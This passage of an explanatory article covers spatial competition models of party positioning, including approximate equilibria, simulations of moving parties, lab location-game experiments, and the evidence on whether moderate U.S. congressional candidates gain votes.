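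If three agents are at 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7 and voters are evenly spread, the outer agents get 40% of the vote each. Either could get almost 50% by moving right next to the middle agent. The middle agent gets 20% and could get almost 30% by jumping just outside either rival. So no agent can gain more than 10 percentage points by moving.

No other arrangement does better. The middle agent can get at most $\varepsilon$ of the votes from each side, or a neighbour would gain more than $\varepsilon$ by moving right up to it and taking them. The middle agent gets the votes from half of each gap, so each gap is at most $2\varepsilon$ long. It has at most $2\varepsilon$ of the votes in total and can gain at most $\varepsilon$ by jumping just outside either rival, so at most $3\varepsilon$ of the voters lie beyond each rival. The two gaps and the two outer stretches make up the whole line, so $10\varepsilon$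 is at least 1.

For other distributions, the middle agent might get less than half of the voters in a gap, so the bound is a little weaker. The midpoint between the outer agents divides the stretch between them into two halves. The middle agent could take either half by standing right beside an outer agent, so each holds at most $3\varepsilon$. The bound on the total vote is now $12\varepsilon$, so under any distribution, some agent can always gain at least a twelfth of the vote. Since many elections are decided by less than that, Bhaskar and Pyne conclude that three-candidate contests are highly unstable. They also found a distribution with positions from which no agent can gain more than a twelfth.

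A simple way to limit the gains with more agents is to place $m$ agents so that they cut the line into $m+1$ stretches with equal numbers of voters. An agent that jumps into a stretch it does not border gets all its votes from that stretch, so it gets at most $1/(m+1)$ of the votes. An agent that moves left without passing its neighbour can gain at most the $1/(m+1)$ of voters between that neighbour and its old position, because it already had any voters it wins to the right of its old position. The same holds for a move to the right, so no agent gains more than $1/(m+1)$.

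This is close to the best possible guarantee. Bhaskar and Pyne describe a distribution so crowded towards the left end that, for any point $y$, hardly any voters lie between $y/2$ and $y$. Every agent except the leftmost then gets almost no voters from its left. An agent with another to its right can get only about $\varepsilon$ from that side, because otherwise the next agent would move beside it. So each of the $m-1$ gaps between agents holds at most about $\varepsilon$. An inner agent has about $\varepsilon$ in total and could move to either end, so each end holds at most about $2\varepsilon$. The gaps and ends together contain all the voters and hold at most about $(m+3)\varepsilon$, so $\varepsilon$ must be at least about $1/(m+3)$.

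For three agents this lower bound is ⅙, and Bhaskar and Pyne showed that ⅙ is always achievable. They place the outer agents so that a third of the voters lie beyond each, and choose the middle agent's position so that it has exactly a sixth of the voters on one side.

If agents can share a position, the figure for three agents improves to 1/7. In one such arrangement on the crowded distribution, two agents share the point with 3/7 of the voters to its left, and the third takes the point with 3/7 to its right. The pair also gets almost all of the 1/7 between the two points, so its members have about 2/7 each. Either of them could get 3/7 by moving slightly left, and the third agent could raise its share from 3/7 to 4/7 by moving in beside the pair. Each of these moves gains about 1/7, and no arrangement on this distribution makes the largest available gain smaller.

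A gain within the limit of $1/(m+1)$ can still be large relative to an agent's current vote. With 99 agents, nobody can gain more than 1% of the vote, but the average agent has only about 1% to begin with, so some may be able to at least double their votes. Bhaskar and Pyne leave bounds on proportional gains as an open question. An approximate equilibrium is most convincing as a prediction when agents have a reason not to move, such as voters' distrust of parties that change position.

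Equal stretches can also be much worse than necessary. With four agents and evenly spread voters, an exact equilibrium exists, but the general guarantee only limits gains to 20%. In their paper on computing equilibria, Bhaskar and Pyne give an algorithm for finding better arrangements. If some arrangement limits every gain to $\varepsilon$, the algorithm finds one in which no agent can gain much more than $\varepsilon$. It puts a grid of points on the line and searches them with dynamic programming, as it does for a common list. A grid is enough because small moves change vote shares only slightly. If every agent moves by at most $\delta$ and the density of voters is never above $M$, each boundary between agents moves by at most $\delta$, and no vote share changes by more than $2M\delta$. The most any agent can gain therefore rises by at most $4M\delta$, which is 0.2% of the vote when voters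 are evenly spread and grid points are 0.001 apart.

### Parties that keep moving

Real parties can adjust their positions from one election to the next. In the example with {1, 7} and {2, 6}, if the parties take turns switching candidates, they cycle through all four pairs of nominees. Each party then uses each candidate half the time and party 1 averages three votes, as in the mixed equilibrium. This match is partly a coincidence. If party 1 loses one vote by nominating its candidate at 7, the parties still follow the same cycle, but in the mixed equilibrium party 2 nominates its candidate at 2 three quarters of the time. The long-run frequencies do approach an equilibrium if each party instead keeps choosing the best response to all of its opponent's past choices. Julia Robinson proved this in 1951 for two-player games in which the payoffs have a fixed total.

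Campbell and Ackland (2026), in *A computational model of spatial politics*, adapted a method from statistical physics for simulating particles that move randomly but tend towards low energy. In their model, parties move randomly but tend towards positions with more votes. Each party tries a random step, typically about 7% of the length of the line, and takes it if it wins votes. If the step would reduce the party's votes from $V_1$ to $V_2$, the party still takes it with probability $e^{(V_2-V_1)/T}$, where $T$ measures how volatile parties are. A party therefore accepts a loss of $T$ votes with probability 37%, and a loss of $3T$ with probability 5%.

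Because the parties never stop moving, Campbell and Ackland measured their average distance from the centre, on a scale where the centre is 0 and each end of the line is 1. They ran each simulation for 2,000 steps with evenly spread voters. Different starting points gave different final positions but the same average distance.

| Parties | One issue, passing allowed | One issue, no passing | Two issues |
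|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.34 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.46 |
| 5 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.51 |

Two parties stay near the centre, but adding a third drives them apart. When parties may pass each other, a middle party squeezed between its rivals moves past one of them, and the others follow it outwards. Downs's rule that parties may not pass each other seems to push three parties even further out, but the difference is only about twice its margin of error, and with five parties there is no difference.

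These averages do not match the equilibria well. Three agents using Shaked's probabilities would average 0.25 on this scale, and four agents in their pure equilibrium at ¼ and ¾ would average 0.5. The simulated parties probably drift away from the four-agent equilibrium because an agent can leave its pair for the gap in the middle without losing votes, and they accept every move that loses no votes.

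With two issues and most voters near the centre, several parties form a ring around the centre, and 20 parties form a second ring as well. Campbell and Ackland also tried splitting voters into two camps, with opinions on the two issues so closely linked that the distribution of opinion on each issue alone still has a single peak in the middle. Two parties went to the centre, between the camps. Four parties split two and two between the camps, so whichever pair won would govern with policies away from the most popular position on both issues.

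In other runs, voters were less likely to turn out for a distant party, and those with extreme views counted for more, as activists might. Lower turnout alone moved two parties slightly apart if voters were fairly evenly spread, but very low turnout brought them closer again. Giving extreme voters more weight had a larger effect, and the two changes together pushed parties out further than the sum of their separate effects. When both effects were strong and there were two issues, four parties settled near the corners of the square of opinions and stayed there for about 7,000 steps before any of them switched corners.

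## Do people and parties behave as these models predict?

Campbell and Ackland's parties follow programmed rules, so they can't show what people would do. Economists have studied this by paying students to play location games. The experimenter decides where the customers are, how they choose and which positions are available, so if players end up somewhere unexpected, the cause must be how they play.

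### Two and three players in the laboratory

In 1993 Jamie Brown-Kruse and colleagues had 24 pairs of players choose locations along a line, in a design described by Mangani and Patelli (2001) in *The Max-Min Principle of Product Differentiation*. Each pair stayed together for 4 to 15 periods, with a fixed price and simulated customers spread evenly along the line. Players who could not communicate gathered near the middle. Those who could exchange anonymous messages mostly settled at ¼ and ¾, which gave the pair the highest joint profit.

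The messages were not binding, but when the same two sellers meet repeatedly, staying apart can be an equilibrium because each can punish the other for moving closer. So both outcomes are consistent with theory. Two parties competing for a fixed number of votes would have no such reason to cooperate, since one party's gain is the other's loss.

The experiment closest to the models with short lists of positions is a follow-up described in Dix and Auerbach's *Myopia in dynamic spatial games*. Brown-Kruse and David Schenk let some players choose only between the centre and one edge of the market. These players reached the most profitable arrangement more often than those who could choose from the full range.

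Mangani and Patelli ran an experiment with 60 economics students in Trento. Each student chose a position on a square, 100 units by 100, and then a price. In theory, two sellers should avoid a price war by going to opposite sides of the square, 100 units apart. In the experiment, they were 32 units apart on average, and the most common distance was zero. In two later versions of the game, the average distance fell to 24 and then 19 units. Prices fell at first but levelled off at around 20 on a scale from 1 to 100, so meeting in the middle did less harm to sellers than it should in theory.

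Three players competing only for customers have no pure equilibrium, so an experiment has to test whether they choose each position about as often as a mixed equilibrium predicts, rather than whether they settle at particular positions. Collins and Sherstyuk (1999), in *Spatial Competition with Three Firms*, compared players' choices with Shaked's equilibrium, in which everyone picks at random from the middle half of the line. They ran four sessions, each with 9 to 18 players and 35 periods, in which players chose whole numbers from 0 to 100. The price was fixed, so players could earn more only by attracting more customers.

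The players mostly chose positions in the middle half and did not crowd together at the centre. But they were more dispersed than Shaked's equilibrium predicts, and often chose positions outside the middle half. Collins and Sherstyuk considered whether inexperience, a willingness to accept slightly less than the best payoff, or dislike of risk could explain this. Mangani and Patelli find only dislike of risk a convincing explanation.

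A cautious player might leave the predicted range to reduce risk. Against two rivals who follow Shaked's probabilities, a player at 0.2 always gets at least 22.5% of the customers, and expects only 2.5 percentage points less than at the much riskier centre. Because the difference is so small, carelessness could produce the same choices, and it is hard to rule out from the positions alone.

### Four players and the timing of moves

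With four players, the equilibrium has two at ¼ of the way along the line and two at ¾. When Steffen Huck, Wieland Müller and Nicolaas Vriend tested this in 2002, play did not settle at those positions. Players gathered near them, but also in the middle of the line.

Kephart and Friedman (2015), in *Hotelling revisits the lab*, found that four players again failed to settle when they repeatedly chose positions simultaneously, but clearly converged towards the quarter points when they could move at any time.

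One possible reason is that when players move simultaneously, a move that would be harmless on its own can lose them customers. In the four-player equilibrium, a player at ¼ loses nothing by moving to ½. But if a player at ¾ also moves there at the same time, the two in the middle split a quarter of the customers, while the two who stayed get 37.5% each. All four then have to guess who will move back. If players can move at any time, the second player sees the first one arrive at ½ and can stay at ¾.

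Hanaki, Tanimura and Vriend (2017), in *The Principle of Minimum Differentiation Revisited*, offer an explanation for the clustering near the centre. They simulated three to eight players on a line with at least 3,001 positions. In each round, every player chose a best response to the others' previous positions, except that one choice in a thousand was random. The players spent almost all their time close together near the centre, even though no equilibrium for three or more players has them all clustered there.

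If two of three players are at 0.40 and 0.41, the third does best just to the right of 0.41, where it gets almost 59% of the customers. Each of the others then wants to jump to the right too, so the group gradually moves towards the centre. Once there, it has no reason to move far from it, because the larger side of the market is always the side towards the centre.

This account only partly fits the experiments. Hanaki and colleagues cite the three-player and four-player experiments as showing more choices near the centre than the theory predicts, which is hard to reconcile with Collins and Sherstyuk's own report of too much dispersion. Hanaki and colleagues also found much the same clustering when simulated players moved one at a time. Kephart and Friedman's players, who also did not move simultaneously, went to the quarter points.

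The evidence is better for the main assumption behind these simulations, that people are short-sighted. Dix and Auerbach had 90 players, in groups of five, compete for territory on a grid of 21 by 21 squares. The players took turns in random order, each time staying put or moving one square. They earned about $20 each, depending on their average territory over the session. A calculator showed them how much territory any arrangement would give them, and recorded what they looked up.

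Only 307 of the 2,178 moves looked like attempts to plan for what rivals would do later. Players who made more such moves earned no more than the others, while those who most often took the best immediate option earned more. The calculator may have encouraged short-term play, since it showed only the immediate result of a move. Still, the players had over an hour to find out whether planning ahead would earn them more.

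### Where real candidates stand

Nobody controls who is available to stand in an election. If both parties could nominate anyone and cared only about votes, their nominees in a two-way race should take positions next to each other, but candidates for the U.S. House of Representatives do not. Ansolabehere, Snyder and Stewart (2001), in *Candidate Positioning in U.S. House Elections*, studied races from 1874 to 1996 and found that candidates mostly took their national party's position and adjusted little to their own district. They adjusted more between the 1940s and the 1970s, and less again after that. Fowler and Fu (2026) describe the distance between the parties in Congress as large and growing, and find this paradoxical because both parties could win more seats with more moderate candidates.

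Primaries alone seem too weak to explain such a wide gap. Hall and Snyder compared serious candidates for Congress and found that more extreme candidates do better in primaries, but only slightly. Moderates do better in general elections, by enough to make up for their disadvantage in primaries, so the winners are slightly more moderate than the losers.

The distance between two nominees doesn't prove that a party ignored the median voter, because the party may have had nobody near the median who was willing to run. Election records list the people who stood, and sometimes those who lost a primary, but not those who declined to run or were never asked. Models in which each party picks its nominee from a list of potential candidates are therefore hard to refute, since almost any pair of nominees could be an equilibrium for some pair of lists.

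It is easier to test whether candidates move towards a rival when they get the chance. Di Tella and colleagues (2025) studied elections with two rounds, such as those in France. When the first-round leader faces an opponent who only just qualified, the leader's platform becomes more similar to that opponent's than to that of a candidate who narrowly missed the second round. A Hotelling-Downs agent would also move towards its opponent, although a more similar platform need not be closer to the median.

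### When an extremist narrowly wins a primary

In a close primary, the party could have nominated either of two candidates. Suppose that in some districts the more extreme candidate beats a moderate by 51% to 49%, and in others loses by the same margin. Chance plays a large part in results this close, so the two groups of districts should be alike on average in everything except the nominee. If the party does worse in the general election where the more extreme candidate was nominated, the nominee is the likely cause. Statisticians call this a regression discontinuity design because they look for a jump in general-election results at the point where one candidate overtakes the other in the primary.

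Hall (2015), in *What Happens When Extremists Win Primaries?*, studied House primaries from 1980 to 2010 and judged how extreme candidates were by the sources of their campaign money. When the more extreme candidate narrowly won the primary, the party's share of the general election vote was 9 to 13 percentage points lower than when the more moderate candidate narrowly won, and its chance of winning the seat was 35 to 54 points lower.

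For comparison, suppose voters are evenly spread along the line and always choose the nearer nominee. Moving one nominee towards a fixed rival then moves the boundary between their voters half as far. A penalty of 9 to 13 points would therefore mean that the moderate and the extremist were 18% to 26% of the line apart, which is a large gap for two members of one party, though not an impossible one. The gap would be larger still if many voters always backed their own party.

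Hall's result supports the model's assumption about voters but not its assumption about parties. A party that wanted votes above all would nominate the moderate, but parties nominated the extremist in roughly half of these very close primaries.

The design works only if the two groups of districts are alike, and in one later study they were not. Hall and Thompson (2018) used it on primaries from 2006 to 2014 and concluded that extremists lose mainly because they bring out the other party's voters. In March 2025, after the political scientist Adam Bonica contacted them, they reported an imbalance in their data (Hall and Thompson 2025). In the previous presidential election, the party had received 6 to 12 points less in the districts where the extremist narrowly won the primary than in the other group. The party would probably have done worse in those districts with any nominee, so the original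 estimate is unreliable. The correction does not directly apply to Hall's 2015 article, which used a longer period, but the two periods overlap.

Other estimates are much smaller than Hall's. Good Authority's *Do moderate candidates really do better in elections?* describes an analysis of close primaries that puts the penalty for an extremist at 2 to 5 points, depending on the measure of extremism. The same analysis finds that a candidate who is more moderate by one standard deviation, a fairly ordinary difference, gets 1.56 points more. If that is all a party can gain by choosing a somewhat more moderate nominee, two nominees can be far apart and still be in an approximate equilibrium.

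Bonica, Kasey Rhee and Nico Studen tried to separate persuasion from turnout. They used 3.4 million observations from precincts, the small areas in which Americans vote, in state and federal elections from 2016 to 2022. Comparing votes within a precinct holds turnout fixed, so any difference should come from how people vote rather than who shows up. They found that moderation helps, "but not by much".

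### The argument over moderates in 2025

In October 2025 The New York Times argued that moderate candidates for Congress do about 4 points better than others. Morris (2025), in *The New York Times is wrong about the electoral value of moderation*, objected to the newspaper's methods. In a separate analysis, Morris found that moderate Democrats beat the median Democratic candidate by 1 to 1.5 points on average, with an uncertainty range from 8 points worse to 10 points better.

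These numbers are easy to misread because some measure a candidate's share of the vote and others measure the margin between two candidates. If 1% of voters switch from the loser to the winner, the winner's share rises by one point and the margin by two. Morris's figure is a margin, so in a two-way race it equals 0.5 to 0.75 points of vote share. The 1.56 points in Good Authority's article are vote share, which equals a margin of about three points.

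*The New York Times’ “Moderation Advantage” Is a Statistical Illusion*, from Bonica's newsletter data4democracy, went further than Morris. It argues that the moderates in the newspaper's data did better because more of them were incumbents and they had more money. After accounting for those two factors, it finds no statistical evidence of any advantage from moderation.

Whether that is the right comparison depends on why moderates have more money and hold more seats. If a House member has won three elections partly by being moderate, comparing that member only with other incumbents understates the effect of moderation. But leaving out incumbency overstates that effect if the member won because the seat was safe. The newspaper's data can't easily separate the two cases.

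The Argument, a magazine, shared some of the concerns about method but still sided with the moderates. It reanalysed the newspaper's data using scores from the election analysts Split Ticket, which compare each candidate's result with an estimate of how the race should have gone, so the answer depends heavily on that estimate. According to Noahpinion's *Moderation is good for its own sake*, Bonica and Jake Grumbach dispute how Split Ticket calculates its scores, and each side defends its own method.

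Some of the disagreement may be about different periods. Boston Review (2026) argues that moderates used to have a real advantage but have largely lost it as voters came to treat every race as a contest between the national parties. Consistent with this, Hall's large effect comes from elections up to 2010, and most of the small ones come from more recent elections. But the imbalance in the 2018 study suggests that some early estimates may have been too high, so the advantage may have fallen less than the estimates have.

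The writer Matthew Yglesias has raised a different objection, which Noahpinion discusses. He thinks the usual measures miss what matters, which is whether a candidate openly breaks with the party on a few issues voters care about. A candidate can do this while voting with the party most of the time and taking money from its most committed donors. He also expects the Democrats to gain more if the whole party moves to the centre, because a moderate nominee now has to answer for the party's less popular positions. Comparing one Democrat with another in the same year can't test this, since both carry the same party's reputation.
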